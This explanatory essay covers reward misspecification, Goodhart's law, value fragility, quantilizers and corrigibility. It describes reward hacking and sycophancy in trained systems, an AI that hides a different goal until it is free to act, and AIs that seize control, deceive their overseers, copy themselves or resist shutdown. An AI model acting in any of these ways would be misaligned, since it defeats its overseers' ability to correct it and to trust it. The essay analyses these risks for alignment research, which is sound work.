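# How close must a learned objective be to intended values for good outcomes?

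## What it means for an objective to be slightly wrong

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them to score higher. The rule that produces the scores is the system's objective, and it rarely matches exactly what the developers want. A central question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, is how close the match must be for the results to be good. Some researchers think even a small mismatch ruins nearly everything once a capable system pursues the objective hard. Others think most mismatches do little harm, or that people can repair them in time. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "small", which has several meanings here.

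### An assistant and its reward model

A company training a chat assistant wants answers that are true, useful, safe and pleasant to read, in proportions that shift with the question. The intended objective, or true reward, is the score each answer would get if somebody could write all of that down. Nobody can, so the company trains the assistant on a substitute, called the proxy. For language models, the proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the network until the gap between its two scores predicts their choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the formula used for this, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives an answer scored one point higher about a 73% chance of being chosen.

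The assistant is a policy, which is a rule, usually with some randomness, for turning a prompt into an answer. The base policy is the version before this stage of training. Training samples answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT, where the score combines several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

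Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the proxy instead of the one that is best for the true reward. If the best possible assistant would average 0.9 on the true reward, and the assistant that scores highest on the proxy averages 0.7, the regret is 0.2. Regret depends only on these two top policies, so it can be large even when the proxy and the true reward agree on almost every answer.

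*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) concludes that designers routinely cannot specify a reward perfectly and should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what they intend. It compares the problem to a firm drafting a contract. Covering every contingency is costly or impossible, and some of the relevant information does not exist yet, so the parties sign an incomplete contract and often expect to renegotiate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a reward signal as compressing a many-sided human objective into something much smaller. This compression is not always harmful, since a single number can rank the options for a particular task perfectly well, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. It becomes dangerous when the number omits or mismeasures something and the optimizer can exploit that.

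### What can be wrong with a proxy

A proxy can leave out something people value, give the right things the wrong weights, or define a concept wrongly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use similar categories in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They explained the categories using road traffic and built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments.

Their example of omission is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Similarly, an assistant's raters may see one answer at a time and never learn whether the advice worked. How much harm an omission does depends on what the proxy still includes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, a plan that scores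 higher than another on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy includes only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. The paper's rule of thumb is that an omission is safe if everything left out matters less, in total, than any single thing left in.

Misweighting looks like the milder error. The objective includes all the right considerations but weights them wrongly, as when a traffic controller gives carbon emissions too little weight relative to commute time. In the robot example, a proxy that values the rooms equally does no harm if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal weights fail, because the proxy ranks the attic plus the bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

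A real case occurred in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User approval was reasonable to include in the reward, but it had too much influence on the total.

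The remaining kind of error concerns what a word in the objective refers to. Pan and colleagues scored "little congestion" by average vehicle speed instead of average commute time. The larger models they trained learned to stop a car on the on-ramp and keep it from merging. This raised the average speed on the highway, but it also raised the average commute time because the people in the stopped car were stuck. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder example. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward partly treated creature words as playfulness. A later audit by the company found that, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem without them.

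The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Pan and colleagues classify a proxy that ignores political cost in a pandemic simulation as a wrong concept, where others would call it an omission. Their results suggest that some kinds may be more harmful than others. One of the four misweighted proxies led to a policy with low true reward, as did three of the four proxies with a wrong concept and the only proxy with restricted scope. But nine cases are too few to rank the kinds, and in an Atari game where misweighting had seemed harmless, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

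### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

All of these errors can go unnoticed until something optimizes the objective. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

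Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers, half long and half short. Informative answers tend to be longer, so 40 of the 50 long answers are good, but only 20 of the 50 short ones are. Length is then a useful sign of quality, because 80% of long answers are good compared with 60% of all answers. If the assistant is then rewarded for length and pads every short answer with filler, all 100 answers are long, but only the same 60 are good. Length no longer helps identify the good ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of a cue that a reward model might learn because it correlates with quality, even though it doesn't cause it.

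*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the intended goal. The first is the causal confusion in the padding example. The second is that any correlated measure is imperfect, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. The third is that someone deliberately manipulates the measure. In the fourth, the extremal case, optimization moves beyond the ordinary outputs for which the correlation held and reaches outputs that behave quite differently.

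"Pressure" needs a number too. Optimization pressure is how far training has pushed a policy towards a high proxy score, and the usual gauge is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the new policy and the base policy. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x) · ln( new(x) / base(x) )

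If the base policy writes a long answer half the time and the trained policy does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which equals 0.53 bits. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. According to Lambert, most training from human feedback as of 2026 subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to stop the policy from drifting too far.

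### Three outputs, worked through

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, offers an example small enough to check by hand. For some prompt the assistant can give only three outputs. One might picture a sound answer, a vague one, and a confident answer with invented references. Their true scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. They also have a spurious quality that the raters' choices happened to favour (an authoritative tone, say), with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy puts weight 0.6 on the true score and 0.4 on the spurious one:

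- Output 1: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- Output 2: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- Output 3: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

The base policy gives the first two outputs 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, for an average true score of 0.743. The proxy ranks the sound answer well above the vague one, and its correlation with the true score under this policy is about 0.88. But it scores output 3, the worst of the three, highest. A policy that fully optimizes the proxy always gives output 3, for a true score of 0.4. The best policy would score 0.9, so the regret is 0.5.

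What happens on the way there is at least as instructive. When training maximizes the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(proxy score / λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller λ means more pressure. Putting the numbers into that formula gives the following, with rounded shares:

| λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average true score | KL from base (nats) |
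|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 3.91 |

Moderate optimization pressure helps by shifting probability from the vague answer to the sound one, as the company wanted. Past a certain point, in the range called overoptimization, the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. By the end, the assistant does worse than it would have with no training on the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this comparison to define reward hacking, which occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

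The example also shows that the size of an error is a poor predictor of the regret it causes. Had the proxy put weight 0.62 on the true score instead of 0.6, output 1 would have had the highest proxy score, 0.634 to 0.628, and the regret would have been zero. Gans chose the numbers to show that such a reversal is possible. They are not evidence of how often outputs like the third exist for real reward models, or of how much optimization pressure it takes to find one.

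### Three answers

One view is that the objective must be almost exactly right, because a powerful optimizer will find whatever the objective overrates and give up nearly everything else to get it. Another is that a rough objective will do if nobody optimizes it hard, which in the table means stopping near the third row. A third is that a rough objective will do if people notice its errors in time and the system accepts their corrections.

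These answers rest on different views about several narrower questions. One is whether optimization always sacrifices what an objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under stated assumptions, optimization drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. Another is whether the typical size of the error matters much. In a simple model where the measure equals the goal plus an error, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a weak effect for normally distributed errors, but when extreme errors are common enough, the relationship between measure and goal reverses among the top scores. People also disagree about how much information a safe objective would need, whether any measure of distance between two reward functions can bound regret, and whether a reward model that is accurate on familiar cases can be trusted on unfamiliar ones.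 The hope of correction depends most on whether trained models' errors shrink, persist, or spread under further training.

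## The view that the objective must be almost exactly right

Value fragility is the claim that optimizing hard for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything worth having. Its best-known source is *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Readers easily mistake the essay's claim for a stronger one.

### Yudkowsky's claim

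Yudkowsky wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a "goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". He did not define "metamorals", but he seems to mean the standards by which people judge that a change in their morals is an improvement. This condition is demanding, though it doesn't require a perfect copy of human morals. He also conceded that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but claimed that more than one possible blow would do so by itself.

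He also did not want the future to resemble the present. If human standards guide the future and things go right, he expects a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures no human could follow. Without that guidance, he expects a dull future. His example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal gives value to nothing else.

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one superb experience and replay it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them, though he was unsure that this is possible. In another essay,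 *In Praise of Boredom*, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities. He thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. Any agent that wants the best option has to try several, and some restlessness helps with that. But once further searching is unlikely to turn up anything better, an efficient agent settles on the best option so far and repeats it. People go on wanting novelty because evolution turned a useful habit into a desire in its own right. A mind without that desire has made no mistake that more intelligence would reveal, since repetition is the right choice by that mind's own standard.

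An invented example shows how much value such an omission can destroy. Suppose a mind chooses one of 100 experiences for a person on each of 100 days. The best is worth 10 to the person and the others 8 each, and every repeat is worth half as much as the time before. Having each experience once gives the person 802. A mind without boredom chooses the best one every day and values the result at 1,000, but the person gets only about 20, a loss of 97.5%. If a mind with the same error in its objective can change only five days of the varied schedule, the person still gets about 772, a loss of less than 4%.

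*Value is Fragile* does not fully argue for its conclusion. Yudkowsky said that three quarters of his earlier posts were part of the defence and that summarizing it would take more than a day. He has also made a stronger claim elsewhere, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky wrote that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI with the mutated version would fall off rapidly. The boredom example does not establish this claim about small changes in general, because deleting boredom changes the list of values only slightly but removes one item completely.

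### The version of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the book's companion site, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* repeats the 2009 thought experiment, in which a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty gives the world the same "best" day for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares do not find this plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely keep the AI from acting until they had finished.

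Their next example is an AI whose drives merely resemble human ones. It might have something like curiosity but pursue it without being conscious. It might also have something like a wish to conserve humanity, but edit people to suit its taste, much as human conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature. Unlike the 2009 examples, which remove part of an otherwise accurate set of values, this one makes the values themselves inaccurate.

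This matters for the common hope that an AI with a little concern for people would spend a little of its vast resources on them. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has human values in full but gives them a tiny weight from an AI that has only an approximation of them. The first might leave people a billionth of the universe and let them live well there. The second might prefer "free people getting what they want" and satisfy some version of that preference by granting every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It could also hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. By the same reasoning, acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't show that an AI is 95% nice.

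Yudkowsky and Soares write that people would not have to list every desire with its correct weight if they could build an AI that was motivated to do what people mean. The problem would then be no harder than getting the AI to care about the right notion of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. They doubt that present training methods could achieve even this, but they do not say that the values must be so perfect that nobody should try.

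In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict a large error. They write that what AIs really want "will bear little resemblance to anything nice", as quoted in Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Their fallback argument is that value is fragile, so even if developers did far better than the book predicts and barely missed the target, the result would probably still be a catastrophe. Carlsmith criticizes one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025).

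### The argument in steps

The case for fragility drawn from these texts has seven premises. The brackets show whether each premise is about the size of the error or the power of the optimizer.

1. A good future needs several things at once, and without certain of them it is worth almost nothing. (Size: this fixes what an error costs.)
2. Training leaves the system with an objective that omits or distorts at least one of those things. (Size.)
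3. Becoming more intelligent does not correct the objective. (Size: the error does not shrink by itself.)
4. The system searches a far larger range of options than people have ever faced and takes the one that scores highest. (Power.)
5. In that larger range, a high score is no longer a sign of human value, so the option the system takes is no better for people than a random one. (Both.)
6. A random option is worth almost nothing to people. (Neither: this is about human values.)
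7. The system has enough control that nobody can put back what is missing. (Power.)

On this view, intelligence will not correct a bad objective because the world gives an agent evidence against its false beliefs but not against its goals. When an agent has a false belief, reality "hits back" at its wrong predictions, as Yudkowsky puts it in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. An engineer who is wrong about metal fatigue sees the bridge crack, but a machine that wants paperclips and gets them has no evidence that anything has gone wrong.

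The collapse of the correlation is the hardest step to defend. Carlsmith calls the literature on the extremal case of Goodhart's law the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. If the wrong score and the true one are uncorrelated over the larger range, people should expect the option that is best by the wrong score to be no better than a random one. He does not think this shows that an objective has to be exactly right, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. Theorems on incomplete objectives, such as the one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions for one kind of case.

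Optimizing a proxy can cause a collapse only if the proxy is badly wrong about at least one available option. If the proxy differs from the true score by at most ε on every available option, the regret is at most 2ε, however hard anyone optimizes. This is because the option with the highest proxy score has a true score no more than ε below its proxy score, and that proxy score is no more than ε below the best true score. In the earlier example with three outputs, the proxy was off by up to 0.28, so the regret could be at most 0.56, and it was 0.5.

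The premise that random outcomes are worthless depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky finds a random arrangement of matter boring, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of rocks or paperclips. For that person, slightly wrong values may be much less dangerous.

Fragility is also easy to confuse with a claim about reflection. Fragility is the claim that optimizing one finished set of values gives bad results by the standards of another, slightly different set. It doesn't address whether two agents who start out slightly different would reach the same values after thinking them through. Carlsmith treats such convergence as one possible way to avoid the argument's conclusion. If many starting points lead to the same considered values, an AI could start with values somewhat different from ours and still reach the ones we would reach. Without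 convergence, two agents with nearly identical outlooks could come to want very different worlds.

Two agents can have different values without conflict. For example, a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible also satisfies an agent who wants at least one. Similarly, an AI that cared somewhat about how things go by human standards could serve human values alongside its own, provided it understood them well. A lasting balance of power among many AIs with slightly wrong values might also keep them all from extremes, though nobody has convincingly explained why it would. If they instead divided up the universe and each optimized its own part to the limit, every part would be worthless to people.

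Fragility also doesn't explain why an AI would seize control in the first place. If takeover were easy enough, an AI might attempt it to get the last 1% of what it wants, even if a future under human control would give it the other 99%. Fragility matters more when takeover is risky. If small differences in values would make a future run by either side almost worthless to the other, the AI would have more to gain by taking the risk.

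### The objection from learned faces

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* points out that Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* all leave out a whole dimension of value. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) thinks we shouldn't expect this kind of error from a system that learns from data. She writes that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She reproduces eight faces from a website of computer-generated portraits, without cherry-picking, and remembers seeing only one failure there, a face made of neon green goo.

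A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people kept the conclusion that the objective must be almost exactly right after machine learning had changed the method.

Grace calls the distance between human goals and the goals an AI learns *d*. Having few training examples makes *d* larger, and more data helps. Training might also produce a system with an unrelated goal that understands its situation and imitates the intended goal until it is free to act, in which case *d* could be almost anything. If developers avoid such systems, Grace finds it plausible that *d* is very small. She also says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI that valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to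 joy does not seem to her an obvious disaster, even on a cosmic scale. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her points or that a slightly different case for risk avoids them.

The invented example of the 100 days gives Grace some support. Suppose the mind's sense of boredom is much too weak, so that it thinks a repeat keeps 90% of its value when a person would say 50%. With complete control over all 100 days, it has the best experience three times and 97 of the others once each. A person values that at 793.5 out of a possible 802, a loss of about 1%, whereas deleting boredom entirely loses nearly all the value.

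But the mind could have boredom at full strength and a poor concept of what counts as new. If it treats two days as different whenever a cup on the table changes colour, it will live the same day 100 times with a different coloured cup each time, and the person is back to about 20. This error could be hard to notice in training, where days that differ in one way usually differ in many. Grace's objection is weaker against errors of concept like this one, which Yudkowsky and Soares now emphasize, than against errors of weight.

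Another difficulty is that a face generator produces images like the photographs it was trained on, so it only has to model what faces are typically like, whereas a planner searches for the option with the highest score. The comparable task would be to find the image that a face-scoring network rates highest of all possible images. Finding the generator's most probable image would not be comparable, because that image is only a very typical face. When researchers search for the image that most excites some part of a vision network, without constraining the image to be realistic, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns. A score has to be far more reliable to guide a search for its maximum than to rate ordinary examples.

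Grace's defenders can answer that an AI need not plan by searching for the highest-scoring plan. It could draw plans from a learned range of realistic ones and favour those that score well, as image generators combine knowledge of ordinary pictures with a user's request. Staying close to realistic plans makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also rules out plans unlike anything people have tried, some of which may be the reason for building the system. The face example is therefore good evidence about systems that stay near their training data, but it gives little reason to trust a learned objective under unlimited search.

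This evidence is also about learning rather than motivation. A superintelligence would presumably have an excellent model of human values, as it would of chemistry, but might pursue something else. Still, in 2009 it was much less obvious that machines would learn such complicated concepts from examples at all, so their success removes one reason for pessimism, though others remain.

The remaining dispute is over what "close" means. Two objectives that look alike to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and two that are close in that representation may have very different consequences for people. The mind with the coloured cups might have a definition of novelty that differs from the human one by a line of code. Many simple mathematical measures of distance would count that as a tiny change, and by those measures value is fragile. Optimists reply that networks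 learn good measures of similarity, which is how they came to recognize objects that no hand-written rule could capture. Pessimists doubt that the learned measures match human ones for values, and point out that nobody knows how to check. If nobody can say which measure applies, "slightly wrong" has no settled meaning, and neither side can infer much from it.

### Other people's values

The argument sets no minimum on the difference in values it applies to, so it could also apply to differences between humans. Carlsmith makes this point in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would happily repeat a perfect experience for ever, or accept blissful illusions in place of reality, two outcomes that Yudkowsky says would destroy all value. If his friends kept those views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

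Carlsmith uses the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it hardly matters which train a passenger takes between them, but then they split towards opposite ends of the map. Similarly, most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but taken to extremes they recommend very different universes. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering may read the same blogs and argue in the same style, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the others would accept an empty one.

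This reasoning, taken to its conclusion, implies that people can trust only themselves, and perhaps only their present selves, since a book or a love affair may alter their values slightly. Carlsmith does not hold this view, and he says that Yudkowsky does not either. To avoid it, someone who believes that value is fragile needs a further assumption. One option is that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Another is that people's selfish wants would take few resources to satisfy, leaving most for shared ideals, but he asks why we could not then build AIs whose wants are equally easy to satisfy.

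Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If human values after reflection cover a region rather than a single point, a future controlled by an AI whose values fall inside that region is no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by some other human. Someone who would otherwise have had a share in that future could still lose a great deal. But an exact match is no longer required, and the question becomes how far AI values are from human ones compared with how far human values are from each other. Carlsmith points out that people share bodies, genes and ways of growing up that AIs lack, though he adds that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough. Grace suggests that people also learn many of their values from examples, so machine errors might be of a similar size, and that developers could probably make machine learning more accurate than human learning.

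In his review of the 2025 book, Hanson takes its argument to be that knowing how a mind was formed doesn't let anyone predict what it will want, and that happy or valuable minds are rare among the possibilities. He argues that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by culture or selection, whether or not they were machines. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt that joy is so rare, that training predicts nothing about what a mind later wants, and that people lose all influence after an early stage. A reply beneath the review compares values to the design of an engine, which random changes will ruin but someone who understands engines may improve.

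The engine comparison is a fair answer to the objection that the argument would count against all change. It also shows how much depends on whether AI training is more like random alteration or more like competent but imperfect copying of human values. Some people reply to Hanson that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs. He thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes people quite pliable too. The fragility of value cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how training and culture shape desires.

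Carlsmith thinks that many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer if they controlled the future. If he is right, either small differences in values are less destructive than the general argument implies, or something in human nature protects against their effects. In both cases, showing that an AI's values differ from its makers' is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

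Yudkowsky reserves the strictest standard for an AI he calls a "Sovereign". It would run the future without accepting any human attempt to stop it, so it would have to want exactly what people would want after reflection. He describes a corrigible AI as the alternative, which lets people correct it even though its values differ from theirs. On the book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's willingness to be corrected matters much more in practice than whether its initial values are right. They also think this willingness will be hard to preserve as AIs become more capable.

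## The view that a rough objective will do if it is not pursued to extremes

People can accept the argument for value fragility and conclude that nobody should build the all-powerful optimizer it describes. Some researchers would limit how hard an AI optimizes its proxy. Others would let the AI work hard on its assigned tasks but rely on it to refuse certain actions, so that safety would not require its long-term goals to be right.

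### Choosing at random among good plans

Telling an AI to settle for a good enough result does not reliably prevent it from choosing an extreme plan. In a research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and others (2016) imagine a system whose task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, and that plan would pass because a minimum score rules out only weak plans.

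Jessica Taylor's own answer, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works in four steps:

1. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives every possible plan a probability. It might be the chance that a competent person would choose that plan.
2. The system ranks the plans by their proxy score.
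3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution could produce. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01, the system picks at random from the ten with the highest scores. The chance of each of those ten rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so no plan becomes more than 100 times likelier than it was.

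That cap is the source of the safety guarantee. Write D(a) for the base probability of plan a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost, meaning any harm the proxy fails to count. Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If no hidden cost is negative, then:

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

For q = 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times its base level. MIRI's example of a badly specified task is making money on the stock market with no regard for whether this causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of a human trader's possible plans would cause a crash, at a cost to everyone else of $10 billion, and the rest do no hidden harm. The expected hidden cost of a human plan is then $10,000. The quantilizer's plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, so its expected hidden cost is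 at most $1 million. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, a maximizer chooses it every time, at a cost of $10 billion.

The factor of 100 is a worst case, which occurs only when all the hidden cost lies in the top 1% of plans. If hidden cost is unrelated to the proxy score, the expected cost stays at $10,000. The designers don't need to know which case holds, or which plans are harmful.

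Taylor also proved that no other method does better without knowledge of where the hidden harm lies. A strategy that makes some plan more than 1/q times likelier breaks the bound if all the hidden harm lies on that plan. Among strategies within this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the best-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, considers this theorem the important part of the work. The theorem makes quantilization a sensible choice when designers can name a policy they know to be safe but know almost nothing about the harm that departing from it could cause.

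The KL penalty in ordinary training from human feedback limits only the average change in log-probability. Raising one output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times likelier but adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a much larger divergence, about 4.6 nats, yet it can't make any output more than 100 times likelier. How well the penalty protects against bad outcomes depends on how common extreme errors are in the proxy.

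### What the guarantee needs and what it costs

A hundredfold increase in harm is acceptable only if the base level is very low. In the earlier example with three outputs, the base policy gives the worst answer 2% of the time, and that answer has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the worst answer 4% of the time and the sound answer otherwise, for an average true score of 0.88, slightly better than any row of the earlier table. With q = 0.1, it gives the worst answer 20% of the time, and the average falls to 0.80. At q = 0.02 or below, it always gives the worst answer, and the bound offers no protection because it allows a bad answer up to 100% of the time.

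The bound also requires that hidden costs never fall below zero. Suppose half of the base plans carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared the guarantees available under different kinds of proxy error. The quantilizer has the best guarantee if the proxy can greatly overrate plans but can underrate them only by a limited amount. In the reverse case, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better one. If the proxy can err without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that this last case fits fully general, autonomous tasks, since even ordinary human actions can have enormous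 distant effects, good or bad.

Repetition weakens the guarantee too. A system that quantilizes three successive choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of actions a million times (100 × 100 × 100) more likely than under the base distribution. Applying the method once to a whole plan avoids this, but the designers then need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, which Taylor and her coauthors thought was the main difficulty. A random plan from the distribution has to be safe, and one from its top 1% has to solve the task.

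Those two demands conflict when the task is beyond what people normally achieve. An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 100 plans from the base distribution and use the one with the highest proxy score. This also limits hidden harm to 100 times its base level, since 100 draws can make a plan at most 100 times likelier to turn up. But a cure that the base distribution would produce once in a billion attempts takes about a billion draws to find, which raises the limit to a billion times the base level. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the extra computation may make it uncompetitive.

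There is little experimental evidence. Carey tested quantilizers, which learned to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, in three simulated tasks with faulty proxies, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each. In one task, a jumping robot was supposed to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the reinforcement learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks, but only the robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee.

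These results support limiting optimization more than they support quantilizing in particular, because a system that just copied people did about as well or better in two of the three tasks. Copying the best demonstrations also only approximates the distribution in the theorem. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

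Many AI systems optimize mildly only because they cannot optimize harder. Limited capability can sometimes give better results than either very low or unlimited capability, but Taylor and her coauthors point out that developers can rely on it less as systems improve.

### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) does not rely on a numerical limit. He accepts for the sake of argument that long-term goals are fragile under extreme optimization, and he thinks it likely enough that present training methods produce goals that are not exactly right. He concludes that nobody should use these methods to build a Sovereign, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that accepts no human correction.

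Even a Sovereign with perfect values would take control if it could do so easily, because it would have little reason to leave the future to people who quarrel and make mistakes. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions safely and do not take control, whatever they would do with it. Such an AI is corrigible in the broad sense that it is safe despite its imperfect values. In the narrower and more common sense, a corrigible AI also lets people shut it down or change its values. An AI can be safe without being corrigible in this narrower sense, just as most people would resist death and brainwashing but are not trying to kill everyone else.

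A Sovereign's values determine the whole future, so a flaw in them affects everything, but a flaw in a corrigible AI's values may never matter if the AI still does as people ask and rejects what Carlsmith calls rogue options, such as deceiving its overseers, copying itself elsewhere or seizing power.

He hopes to get this from motives that concern actions themselves rather than their results. An honest person in this sense refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead to five lies later. Somebody who wanted to minimize lying would tell the one lie. Likewise, the AI would check whether each available action follows the instructions, and would obey an order to shut down even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. It could still work persistently towards a distant result, but it would do so because its instructions called for it.

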